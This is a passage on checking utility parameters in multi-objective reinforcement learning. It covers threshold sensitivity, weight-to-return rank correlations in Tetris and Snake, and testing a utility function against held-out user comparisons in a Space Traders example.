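A one-point error near 88% is harmless, but at 90% it can increase travel time by more than half. The same check applies to the exponent of a power mean, the baseline for Nash welfare and the reference point of a Chebyshev utility. A designer who has stored a set of policies only has to rescore them. Otherwise each parameter value needs a new training run, so it makes sense to start with the two ends of the range that the user's answers allow.

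If one network is used for many preferences, the designer should also check that its behaviour changes in the right direction when the preference changes. De las Heras Molins and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation between the weight on each objective and the return on it, which is 1 if the return always rises with the weight and −1 if it always falls. In Tetris the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, one objective had a correlation of 0.96 and another −0.66, so putting more weight on the second objective tended to reduce its return, a problem that was not visible in the hypervolume or expected utility.

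However, a low correlation is not always a fault. In Space Traders, for example, raising the threshold from 86% to 90% should not change the agent's behavior. With nonlinear preferences, it is therefore safer to compare the agent's response with computed optima where possible.

None of these checks can show that u describes what the user wants. To test that, the designer should hold back some of the user's comparisons from the elicitation and see whether u predicts them. Ten are enough for a rough check, since random guessing gets eight or more right only about 5% of the time. Some of these comparisons should ask the user to choose between the trained agent's behaviour and the behaviours that other plausible parameters produce, without saying which is which.

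In Space Traders, the designer could ask the user to choose between 90% success in 14.5 units of time and 85% success in 8.5. If the user picks the second, the agent still did what the 88% threshold required, but the threshold was stricter than the user meant. The designer should lower it before training again.
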